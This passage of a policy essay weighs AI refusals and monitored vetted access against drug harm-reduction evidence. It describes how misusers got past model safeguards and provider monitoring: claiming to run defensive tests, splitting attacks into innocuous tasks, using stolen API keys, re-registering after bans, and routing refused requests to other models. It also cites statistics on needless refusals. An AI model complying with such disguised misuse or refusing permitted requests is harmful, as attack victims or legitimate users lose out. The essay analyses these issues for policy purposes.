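*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed almost 50,000 such comparisons. It used a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, such as those made because a model lacks access to current prices.

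| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When voters compared an ethical refusal with an ordinary answer, they preferred the refusal only 4% of the time. They seem to dislike ethical refusals more than responses where the model is unable to help.

They were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when an automated moderation tool had flagged the request, and 7% when it had not. They won 15% when the request was about illegal activity. Longer refusals also did better, perhaps because they included an explanation or offered an alternative. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to requests that the tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the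 dislike that Pasch measured may therefore be of needless refusals, which developers could reduce without helping attackers.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect competition. Their statistical model covers whether users make a risky request and which AI model they think gives the best response, taking refusals into account. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they also refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. They estimate that the market could become more concentrated in favor of proprietary models if every model had to follow the same moderation policy.

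That result implies that part of the demand for open models exists because closed models refuse requests, which is close to the displacement argument itself. But the uniform policy would be hard to enforce because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals.

Votes in a test arena are still weak evidence of switching. Voting takes almost no effort, and the alternative answer is already on the screen. Someone who gets a refusal at work sees only the refusal. To switch, they have to find another model, perhaps pay for it, and move their files and tools, so they may rephrase the request or drop it instead. Arena visitors also choose to take part, and many probably come to test models, so their requests may not resemble ordinary use. The studies make it plausible that refusals send some risky requests to open models, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

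### Misusers and the tools they choose

The best evidence on misusers comes from sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, usually made without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from Stability AI. The company trained the first generation on web data that included a lot of sexual material. It filtered out adult content for the second, but users complained, and it apparently included adult content again for the third, SDXL. Civitai, a website where people share modified models, shows what they built on each generation.

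| Generation | Adult content in training data | Modified models tagged as adult | Adult models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Included | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x (2022) | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL (2023) | Apparently included | 19,015 | 69 |

The drop from 37,075 models to 186 exaggerates the effect of the filter, because few people built anything on the second generation. The ratios imply only about 930 other models based on it, compared with some 76,000 based on the first. Relative to other uses, adult use fell by about 60%. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' design may have contributed. Adult content is only a proxy for abuse, since much of it doesn't show real people.

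Many people who wanted such images did not stop when the filtered version came out. Reddit users called it useless for the purpose and said it had been abandoned, and the older version was still available to download. In the simple model, *d* was probably high, and *u* was whatever the older generator could do. The filter kept a better tool from these users only until the company released SDXL.

Developers' choices still affected which models people misused. In 2025, two families of open-weight video generators, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the search results for ten such families on three adult Reddit forums. If misusers gather around the few capable models with weak safeguards, each developer that filters its training data removes one of their few options. Kamachee and colleagues reject, on harm reduction grounds, the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that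 safeguards are pointless once an unsafe model exists. They argue that making misuse take more effort deters some people even when it can't stop everyone. Harm reduction is rarely used to argue for restricting a capability, but this argument fits the definition.

Bans by distribution sites had similarly mixed results. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, a move the news site 404 Media called a major blow to makers of nonconsensual pornography. Users then reuploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, where some remained for almost five months despite that company's rules. Committed users moved, but casual users may not have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing models from such platforms as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users.

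People can misuse hosted models as well as open ones. At the end of December 2025, people used the hosted image editor of xAI's Grok to make sexualized images, at a peak rate of up to 7,751 an hour. A hosted model that allows misuse may be the easiest tool to use, because it requires no hardware or setup. This suggests that misusers look for whatever takes the least effort, and that refusals by hosted models raise the effort required.

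The evidence on cybercrime is scattered. The attackers the NCSC described in the autumn used both open models and illegal resellers of hosted ones. In other recent breaches, according to AsiaOne, attackers kept using hosted models and got them to comply by falsely describing the work as defensive. An attacker whose request is refused can therefore lie to the same model, buy access through a reseller or switch to an open model.

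Providers cannot easily measure how often refusals and bans move users to open models. A company can describe what an account did before it was closed, but not which model its owner used next. Some attackers may also avoid hosted models because they expect a refusal, so counts of refused requests will not include them. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. That figure measures supply, and some of the demand comes from researchers and hobbyists, so it does not show how many criminals have switched.

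### Estimates of *d* and *u* for each group

The simple model defines *d* and *u* for misusers. The table gives the equivalents for legitimate users, which are the share who continue with a substitute and how useful that substitute is compared with the model they were refused.

| Group | *d* | *u* | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security teams with skilled staff and hardware | Probably high, often to open weights | High for analyzing an attack | A few detailed cases |
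| Security workers without them | Unknown, probably lower | Depends on what they can rent | Inference from those cases |
| Programmers who lose one hosted model | Close to 1, apparently mostly to another hosted model | Close to 1 for routine work | Large datasets with poor labels |
| Makers of sexual deepfakes | High for committed users, unknown for casual ones | Moderate to high, since older models still work | Consistent patterns in indirect measures |
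| Cybercriminals | Above 0, otherwise unknown | High for easy targets, low for the hardest | Scattered reports and capability tests |

The last row matters most for choosing between refusal and vetted access, and a single value of *u* would be misleading there. GLM-5.3 can already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so a criminal refused by a hosted model loses little when attacking a hospital that installs updates late. The same criminal may lose nearly everything when attacking a well-defended network, until open-weight models catch up. Refusals by the best hosted models therefore protect strong defenders more than weak ones.

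Refusals also harm legitimate users unevenly. Hugging Face lost some time at the start of its investigation, then got what it needed from GLM-5.2. A small hospital with no model of its own and nobody to run one may get no help after the same refusal.

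## What monitoring sees and what it stops

A refused user who downloads an open-weight model disappears from the provider's view. Critics of refusals and supporters of vetted access both count this as a serious loss. How much the loss matters depends on what providers achieve with what they see. Monitoring can give them four things:

- a record of what someone tried to do
- a chance to interrupt an attack
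- the identity of the person behind it
- a warning that helps victims, police or other companies protect themselves

In the simple model, *m* is the share of admitted misusers whom monitoring stops for good. It depends mainly on interruption, because recording misuse doesn't stop it. Identifying an attacker or warning a target raises *m* only if the police or the target can act in time.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

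Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

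The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were running defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified the authorities, industry partners and, "as appropriate", affected organizations.

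The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but did not say how many happened before it detected the group and how many in the ten days after. Most of the targets seem to have escaped, but monitoring may not be the only reason, since Claude often claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. There is also evidence that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not remove that access. Monitoring produced a detailed record and useful warnings, but it interrupted the attacks too late for some victims.

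### How later cases came to light

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds a case that did not involve Google's own models. The table compares five cases from the two reports. The providers banned the accounts in the first four, and the fifth probably involved no Google account.

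| Case | How the provider noticed | Harm by then | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected members of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Its own detection | Over a terabyte stolen from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another | Authorities, industry partners and victims |
| Developers of guided weapons in Yemen | Internal investigation | A test launch of a rocket, which apparently failed | Public and private partners |
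| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside researchers | Daily radio broadcasts | Unspecified |
| Research on making the chikungunya virus more dangerous | A filter blocked a grant application | No known attack, but the research continued | Other AI companies and authorities |
| Criminals with an exploit for an unknown software flaw | Research into the criminals' tools | Probably none | The software's maker |

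The ShinyHunters case shows how little time a provider has to interrupt a computer attack. One break-in went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and another went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who looks at an alert the next morning is too late to protect that victim but may still protect the next one, because the group attacked many companies in turn.

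In Yemen, the ban came after the group had built simulation software that works without Claude. Closing an account prevents further help, but the user keeps what they have learned or made.

Monitoring works better when harm builds up slowly. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to a French advertising agency that wrote its articles with Claude. The network had published at least 8,913 articles, but most attracted little attention from real readers before Anthropic removed the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated posts and led to a fake think tank, which also seems to have reached few people. Small audiences are common in such campaigns, so the bans may not explain them. But a propagandist needs weeks to build a following, which gives a provider time to find and remove the account.

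Investigators can detect AI misuse even when they don't host the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not think the criminals in the last row used Gemini, Google's own model, but it inferred that they had used some AI model because their script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google then worked with the software's maker, which may have prevented a mass attack. When criminals switch to open-weight models, investigators therefore lose access to their requests but can still study the attack.

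### What a refusal records

After a refusal, the provider still has a record of the request but usually cannot see what the user does next. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found matching posts online, most of which had no engagement. Without that second request, OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal.

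The chikungunya case also began with a refusal. The blocked grant application led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude, some of them with military ties. The platform's developer had built a system to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. A later version included a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. This is unusually direct evidence of displacement after refusals, though the requests went to another company's model, which did not necessarily have open weights. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

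A provider could learn more about dangerous users by answering more of their requests, but it would also be helping them. In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, and the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic obtained a record of thousands of messages and judged that its models had given mostly clerical help. A provider that lets a weaker model answer can thus keep observing users while helping them less. This works only while the user finds the weaker model worth using, and a good open-weight model would be a tempting alternative.

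### Why providers miss attacks

Attackers often pose as defenders. One group tracked by Google Threat Intelligence Group told Gemini to act as a network security expert auditing a router for flaws. The hospital's security worker could truthfully send almost the same request. Vetted access helps by confirming that she works for the hospital, but it also makes an attacker inside the program harder to spot. The program permits work that would look suspicious elsewhere and blocks fewer requests, so the provider gets fewer leads like the one in the chikungunya case.

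Splitting a task also makes misuse harder to detect. An Iranian group spread the development of spying software across 16 small organizations with free Claude accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into smaller pieces. A Russian buyer of military goods was similarly hard to detect because asking for a price quote or looking up a supplier is ordinary.

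Verifying an account's owner does not show who is using the account if someone has stolen its key. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners, and it broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. ShinyHunters members used one victim's key for about three weeks. If the owner had replaced the key every seven days, as Anthropic's vetted program requires, the thieves would have lost access within a week unless they could steal the new one.

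Banned users also come back. After Anthropic closed the chikungunya platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that make this easier, including a script that registers premium accounts automatically and relay software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Bans that attackers can get around in days do not count toward *m*, and these cases suggest that many bans are like this.

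Even a provider with complete records of its own model may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding people who used several companies' models. In a scheme that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. A second model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third made the pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, so no single conversation revealed the fraud.

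OpenAI had the opposite problem with a Russian influence operation in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes operators who mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, so OpenAI could read about the campaign but mostly did not see them create its content. Operators may also exaggerate in such reports. In February, OpenAI said it could not verify scammers' claims that they were making thousands of dollars a day.

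### What the published cases leave out

No provider has published what share of misuse it detects. The threat reports cover misuse that the companies caught, so readers cannot tell how much went undetected. Anthropic describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" ones, not typical misuse. The companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant, and Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for the kind of vetted access it sells.

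The same problem affects the most encouraging finding for vetted access. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it credits their safeguards. Access to the Mythos models was restricted, so the result fits the view that vetting keeps attackers out. Anthropic could also have found nothing because few attackers tried or because some went unnoticed. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Its failure suggests that access was hard to get, but doesn't show that monitoring would have caught the group once inside.

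False alarms limit how aggressively a provider can act. In the earlier example of a program with 2,000 legitimate users and 5 misusers, suppose an automated monitor flags 90% of the misusers and 1% of the legitimate users. It would flag 4 or 5 misusers and 20 legitimate users, so at least four out of five flagged accounts would be legitimate. If the provider banned them all immediately, it might cut off a hospital that was defending itself against an attack. If a person reviewed each case first, attackers would have more time. Anthropic faced this problem when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

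### Data retention and confidentiality

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests or its answers. Filters can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot go back and connect a month of small tasks that each looked harmless. They uncovered several of these operations by making that kind of connection.

The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide its users' questions, and the users continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. Vetted programs restrict zero data retention for this reason. For example, customers who reach Anthropic's program through Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

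Keeping the data for longer would help investigators but expose customers more. Anthropic's 30-day retention for Fable 5 would barely cover the activist's month of attacks, and an investigator who discovered a longer campaign would find the earliest data already deleted.

Monitoring creates an immediate problem for incident responders. A hospital security worker investigating a break-in has logs that may contain staff passwords, patient records and a map of the network. The hospital may have no right to send these to an outside company, whatever that company promises. Hugging Face avoided this problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Alternatively, the hospital could change the passwords, so that the old ones are useless, and remove patient names before uploading the logs. Both steps take time during an emergency, and removing data can also remove evidence.

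Requests can also reach companies that the user never chose. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. Some contained sensitive information about Moonshot's customers, who thought they were using Kimi. Monitoring exposed the practice, but it also meant that Anthropic held and examined data from people who had never agreed to deal with it.

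Monitoring can harm innocent people if a provider misjudges them. Anthropic withheld the names and countries of the scientists in its biology cases because identifying them could expose them to harm. A provider that passes names to the police also has to judge whether doing so could expose people to harm, but with less time and often incomplete evidence. The risk is greater in countries that criminalize dissent.

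Retaining user data is easiest to justify for a small group of users who want unusually dangerous help and have agreed to the terms. Retaining it for everyone who asks a coding question would expose far more people for each attacker caught. The hospital may reasonably use a monitored model to study public security fixes and a private one for logs it can't share.

### Who hears about misuse

A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. When Backpage closed, the police lost a company that answered their legal requests. AI providers can answer such requests too, and they can contact victims before the police know of a crime, as Anthropic did in the ShinyHunters case. Anthropic also publishes technical details that other defenders can use, such as attackers' internet addresses to block.

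Providers also receive tips from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public information as sources of leads, alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. The propaganda case in the Central African Republic began with a tip from a group that tracks Wagner, the Russian mercenary organization. A provider that investigates outside reports can find misuse that its filters missed, if the records still exist.

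Most of this sharing is at the company's discretion. Anthropic shares intelligence "where appropriate", and Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google works with law enforcement "when appropriate". A hospital can't tell from either phrase whether it would hear about an attack on its network, or how soon. Sharing between AI companies is also informal. Anthropic told other companies about the chikungunya platform and the dating apps, but a company that receives such a warning can decide what to do about it.

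The law requires some reporting, mostly after serious harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. For misuse, the reporting requirement generally covers catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruptions to critical infrastructure. An attack that shut down a hospital could qualify under the EU rule, but neither law is designed to make a provider warn a hospital that someone is planning an attack.

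A broader duty could require an AI provider to notify an identifiable target when it has good evidence of an attack in progress. US law already places a similar duty on online services, which must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it but don't have to search for it. The duty for AI providers should not cover every automated flag, because most flags may be false and would bury the useful reports. A duty based only on what a company knows could also tempt it to monitor less closely, so lawmakers would need to set a minimum standard of monitoring as well.

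### Measuring the stop rate

An outside body could estimate *m* by planting test attackers in a vetted program. The provider's leadership would have to agree, but its monitoring staff should not know which accounts are tests. The testers would use the program's models to attack a simulated hospital network that looks real from the outside, copying methods from the published cases. Some would falsely claim a client's permission, some would split the work among accounts, and others would use a key that a member had pretended to lose.

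The test also needs honest users, because otherwise a provider could get a perfect score by banning everyone. If half of the planted accounts had real permission to attack the network, the evaluators could measure how often the provider cuts off legitimate work.

For each attacker, the evaluators would record whether the provider acted before the attacker first stole data. They would then have the banned testers try to return under new identities or continue with an open-weight model. A tester should count as stopped only if they could no longer do harm, for example because the simulated hospital had received a warning and closed the flaw. The evaluators should report the number of testers stopped separately from the number of accounts closed, because the two may differ greatly.

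Small tests would leave a lot of uncertainty. In the simple model's first scenario, monitoring has to stop more than 70% of admitted misusers. If it stopped 45 of 60 planted attackers, the estimate would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 84%, so the evaluators could not tell whether the program had passed. If it stopped 225 of 300, the interval would narrow to about 70% to 80%, and its lower end would still be roughly at the threshold.

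Planted attackers also test only the methods their designers thought of. Independent auditors could look for other misses by examining a random sample of accounts the provider had not flagged. Since misuse is rare, they would need to sample more heavily from accounts with unusual features, such as new companies or sudden bursts of activity, and then correct their estimate of missed misuse for the uneven sampling. To protect confidentiality, they could work on the provider's systems and publish only totals.

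A third check uses attacks that someone else discovers. Suppose police and security firms find 40 attacks in which criminals used a company's model, and the company had already flagged 10 of them. Its detection rate for that group would be 25%. The rate for all attacks might be lower, because clumsy attackers are probably easier for both the police and the company to catch. The company needs its records to make this comparison, so if it deletes them after 30 days, it can't check attacks that take longer than that to discover.

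## Whether sanctioned access to drugs reduced harm

Doctors have run randomized trials of supervised access to heroin since the 1990s, but nobody has published a comparable test of vetted AI access. Other sanctioned drug programs involve less supervision, and decriminalization involves almost none. The evidence of benefit is strongest for the most closely supervised programs, partly because researchers can randomize patients at a clinic but not the residents of a province. Weak evidence for a looser policy therefore doesn't prove that it failed.

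### Supervised heroin treatment

Some people keep injecting street heroin even while taking methadone, a long-acting opioid, usually swallowed, that prevents withdrawal. Supervised heroin treatment lets them inject pharmaceutical heroin at a clinic two or three times a day while medical staff watch, but they can't take any home.

The English trial, RIOTT, had the most objective measure of street heroin use. *Supervised injectable heroin or injectable methadone versus optimised oral methadone as treatment* (2010) describes 127 patients who had been in oral treatment for at least six months but still injected street heroin on at least half of all days. The researchers randomly assigned them to injected heroin, injected methadone or an optimized dose of oral methadone for 26 weeks. Prescribed heroin would trigger an ordinary drug test, so the laboratory looked for papaverine and other substances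 that indicate street heroin. Treatment counted as successful if at least half of a patient's weekly samples in the second half of the trial were free of these substances. Of the patients on injected heroin, 72% met this standard, compared with 39% on injected methadone and 27% on oral methadone.

Strang, Groshkova and colleagues (2015), in *Heroin on trial*, reviewed this and five other randomized trials. Several of the reviewers had run the trials themselves. Each trial measured success differently:

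| Trial | Patients | Main result, heroin vs. oral methadone | Still in treatment, heroin vs. oral methadone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1998 | 51 | 22% vs. 67% still used street heroin | 93% vs. 92% |
| Netherlands, 2003 | 174 | 56% vs. 31% improved in health or social life | 72% vs. 85% |
| Spain, 2006 | 62 | 8.3 vs. 16.9 days of street heroin in the past month | 74% vs. 68% |
| Germany, 2007 | 1,015 | 69% vs. 55% reduced their drug use | 67% vs. 40% |
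| Canada, 2009 | 226 | 67% vs. 48% reduced drug use or other illegal activity | 88% vs. 54% |
| England, 2010 | 85 | 72% vs. 27% had mostly clean tests | 88% vs. 69% |

The retention figures are harder to interpret than the results for street heroin. *Evidence on the Effectiveness of Heroin-Assisted Treatment* (Smart, 2018), a review for the research organization RAND, notes that 28.8% of the German patients assigned to methadone never started treatment, against 2.3% of those assigned to heroin. Most people in these trials had already tried methadone without success, so some probably joined only for the chance of getting heroin. The Canadian researchers counted patients as retained if they switched from heroin to methadone, and 23 did. Without them, retention in the heroin group falls from 88% to about 68%, still above the methadone group's 54%. Defenders of the trial reply that moving from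 heroin to methadone is a good outcome.

In the Netherlands, the bias was probably in the opposite direction. The methadone patients had a right to heroin treatment after the trial ended, which gave them a reason to stay, and the clinics could expel heroin patients for breaking house rules.

Several trials also found less crime among patients given heroin. One analysis that Smart summarizes found that their odds of offending were 55% lower than those of patients given methadone, even after leaving out a Swiss trial with an unusually large effect. Property and drug offenses accounted for most of the difference. There was little sign of an effect on violence, which was too rare among the patients to measure well. A later Belgian trial found no significant difference in crime overall.

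Heroin was a more dangerous treatment than methadone. Strang and colleagues found about five times as many serious drug-related adverse events with heroin (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 15). Patients' breathing suddenly slowed or stopped after about one in 6,000 heroin injections, and staff revived all of them. At two or three injections a day, an average patient would have such an emergency every five to eight years. Six patients died in the heroin groups and ten in the methadone groups, too few deaths to show whether heroin treatment saves lives.

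Cochrane's *Pharmaceutical heroin for heroin maintenance in chronic heroin dependents*, a 2011 review of eight trials with 2,007 patients, reached similar conclusions. It recommends heroin only for people for whom standard treatment has failed, and only in clinics that can follow them closely.

The benefits can disappear if the supply stops. When the Dutch trials ended and patients had to give up prescribed heroin, 82% of those who had responded to it deteriorated rapidly, according to *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*.

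By 2018, 58 clinics in eight countries offered the treatment. It remains uncommon because it is expensive and politically awkward, and England stopped funding it centrally in 2015. Other opioids may avoid the political problem. In the Canadian trial, a small group of patients who unknowingly received hydromorphone, a prescription painkiller, did about as well as those on heroin. Australia, which once blocked a heroin trial, has begun testing supervised hydromorphone. *Hydromorphone Hopes*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 15 of the first patients there, reports that most cut down or stopped using street heroin within days. A legal supply can therefore differ from the illegal one, though the weaker results for injected methadone suggest that it has to be close.

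### Supervised consumption sites

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they have bought on the street while staff watch for overdoses. The drugs are as unpredictable as they are elsewhere, so any benefit has to come from supervision, clean equipment and referrals to other services. Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 with no reported deaths on the premises, as Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues (2025) note in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*. It is less clear whether the sites reduce overdose deaths in the surrounding city.

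The best-known evidence that supervised injection sites reduce overdose deaths comes from Insite, which opened in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside in September 2003. In *Reduction in overdose mortality*, Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011) used coroners' records to map all 290 accidental overdose deaths in the city from 2001 to 2005. After the site opened, the death rate within 500 meters of it fell by 35%, from 253.8 to 165.1 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 9.3% in the rest of the city. Methadone enrollment was about the same among Insite users who lived nearby and those who lived farther away, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

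But the result is based on 56 deaths before the opening and 33 after, and the confidence interval for the 35% fall runs from 0% to 57.7%. A fall that large is also hard to explain by supervision alone. According to Gariépy and colleagues, Insite supervised only about 5% of the neighborhood's injections in those years, so preventing every death among them would have cut deaths by about 5%, unless those injections were unusually dangerous. The rest of the fall would have to come from safer behavior elsewhere, other causes or chance.

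Later results are less favorable. Gariépy and colleagues found six studies from the fentanyl era, all Canadian. The two with control groups, which are the most reliable, found no significant effect on deaths across British Columbia or Ontario. In individual cities, deaths fell by about six a month in Edmonton after its sites opened, but did not clearly change in Red Deer or Lethbridge. In Toronto, deaths within 500 meters of a site fell by 67%, compared with a statistically insignificant 24% drop farther away.

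These studies could easily miss a real effect. Ontario's sites cover less than 1% of the drug use that puts people at risk, so even perfect supervision at them would barely change the province's death rate. The British Columbia study, Panagiotoglou (2022), *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites*, had to leave out the Downtown Eastside because no other area was similar enough for comparison. It found fewer reported overdoses and emergency visits in other areas that opened sites. Caulkins, Pardo and Kilmer (2019), in *Supervised consumption sites*, had earlier called the causal evidence for benefits "minimal" but saw little reason to fear harm. McGill University's *Do supervised consumption sites bring increased crime* reports that crime, a common fear about the sites, stayed level or fell near nine Toronto sites over ten years.

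All nine of those sites closed in 2025. To defend its closures, Ontario has cited a study of a site in Red Deer, Alberta, that shut in March 2025. The study compared 381 people who had used that site with 300 who used a site in Lethbridge that stayed open. It found no significant change in deaths, emergency visits or ambulance calls for overdoses, but hospital admissions rose.

*Critical Appraisal of "Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure"* (2026), by the Canadian drug policy research group ODPRN, argues that the study of the site closure in Red Deer, Alberta, could not have detected most of the harms that mattered. Only 11 people died in the comparison, and ambulance calls would have had to nearly double for the study to detect an increase. Alberta had also sent a mobile addiction clinic and an overdose response team to Red Deer around the time of the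 closure. The study's lead author heads an Alberta government agency and had been a paid expert witness for Ontario in a lawsuit over that province's site closures. ODPRN says the study did not disclose the payment.

The paper states that its mortality results "should not be interpreted as clear evidence of safety", a caution quoted in a City Journal article otherwise critical of the sites. The agency's press release nevertheless said the closure had not increased overdose deaths, which the paper did not report separately.

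### Needle exchange

Needle exchanges hand out sterile needles and collect used ones, but do not supervise injections. They mainly prevent infections. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, a 2024 overview of 33 reviews, links needle exchange to a 10% to 40% lower risk of HIV and hepatitis C and about half as much equipment sharing. It links methadone and similar treatments to a 50% to 60% lower risk, and combining them with needle exchange seems to work best.

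The dispute is about overdoses. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) compared US counties that opened a syringe exchange with counties that did not. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, but opioid deaths rose by roughly a fifth on average. The effects were largest in rural counties and in places that opened an exchange after fentanyl arrived. If the estimate is right, the exchanges lowered the risk of HIV from injecting but led to more injecting or more dangerous use. Total harm may then have risen, because an overdose kills more quickly than HIV does.

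McKenna disputes this interpretation in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*. One reason for doubt is that fentanyl reached different counties at different times, and a county that opens an exchange may be one where the drug supply is about to get worse. Deaths had followed similar trends in both groups of counties before the exchanges opened, which makes the comparison more credible but doesn't guarantee that fentanyl arrived in both at the same time. The HIV benefit is better established than the overdose harm because many studies support it.

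Political opposition to these programs has grown in the United States. In July 2025, President Trump ordered health officials to stop discretionary grants for harm reduction efforts that, according to the order, only facilitate illegal drug use.

### Safer supply in British Columbia

Like heroin treatment, prescribed safer supply replaces street drugs with pharmaceutical ones, but until recently most patients could take the drugs home. British Columbia began its program in March 2020 so that people could isolate during the pandemic without going into withdrawal. Hydromorphone pills were the most common prescription, and enrollment peaked at about 5,000 people.

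A British trial published in 1980, in which doctors prescribed heroin for patients to inject at home, gave some reason for caution about take-home supply. Smart reports that 12% of these patients had sold some of their prescription, and that 64% were still using illicit opioids regularly a year later, compared with 59% of those on oral methadone. However, many more of the heroin patients stayed in treatment.

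The two main studies of British Columbia's program seem to contradict each other. Slaunwhite and colleagues (2024), in the *BMJ*, compared 5,882 people who received the prescriptions with similar people who didn't. Those who received opioids for at least one day in a given week were 61% less likely to die in the following week, and those who received them for four days or more were 91% less likely. Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared the whole province with Manitoba and Saskatchewan and found that hospitalizations for opioid poisoning rose by 63% after the policy began, with no significant change in deaths.

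Both studies could be right, because one measured outcomes among patients and the other across the whole population. If patients sold some of their pills, the program could have protected them while harming people outside it. But each study has a serious weakness. People who collect prescriptions four days a week probably have more stable lives than people who don't, and no statistical adjustment fully removes that difference. A 91% drop in a week is also larger than the pills alone are likely to explain. The provincial comparison depends on street drugs changing in the same way in all three provinces during the pandemic, but British Columbia's supply was unusually toxic. The program's roughly 5,000 patients would also have had to sell or give away a great many pills to raise hospitalizations by so much in a province of five million people.

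According to leaked Health Ministry slides described in *What Ending Safe Supply Would Change in B.C* (2026), people diverted a "significant proportion" of prescribed opioids. An outreach manager in Victoria said hydromorphone pills sold for as little as a few dollars and reached teenagers, some of whom went on to fentanyl. Nobody has measured how often that happened. The pills are much weaker than fentanyl, so some patients had a reason to sell them and buy something stronger.

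On December 30, 2025, the province began requiring most patients to take each dose in front of a health professional. Enrollment had already fallen to about 3,000 by October, after the government announced the change. Claire Rattée, then the Conservative critic for addictions, took the decline as a sign that many people had been in the program to sell their pills. Jess Wilder, an addictions doctor, described patients who became unstable without the medication and pharmacies that lacked the staff to watch every dose. Enrollment figures don't distinguish people who left because they had been selling their pills from patients who couldn't reach a pharmacy every day. Health records could help, since patients who had been taking the medication themselves would be more likely to overdose after leaving.

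The province now plans to end the program. *Doctors, advocates fear end of safer supply under new B.C. Conservative government* (Joveski, 2026) reported in October that harm reduction advocates were preparing for more deaths. On November 24, Premier Lorne Doerkson told three ministers, including Rattée, to end safer supply and review overdose prevention sites. *BC Shouldn't Pit Harm Reduction Against Treatment, Doctor Says* (Gamage, 2026) reports that the government wants to move the money to prevention and recovery, but that its platform included no new operating money for treatment until the fiscal year starting in April 2027.

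It is hard to tell from recent death counts whether witnessed dosing helped. In May 2026, the province recorded 109 drug deaths, the fewest in a month since February 2020, but also a record 5,129 overdoses. That combination suggests that the street supply or the emergency response changed, and either change would affect far more people than a program with 3,000 patients.

### Decriminalization in Portugal, British Columbia and Oregon

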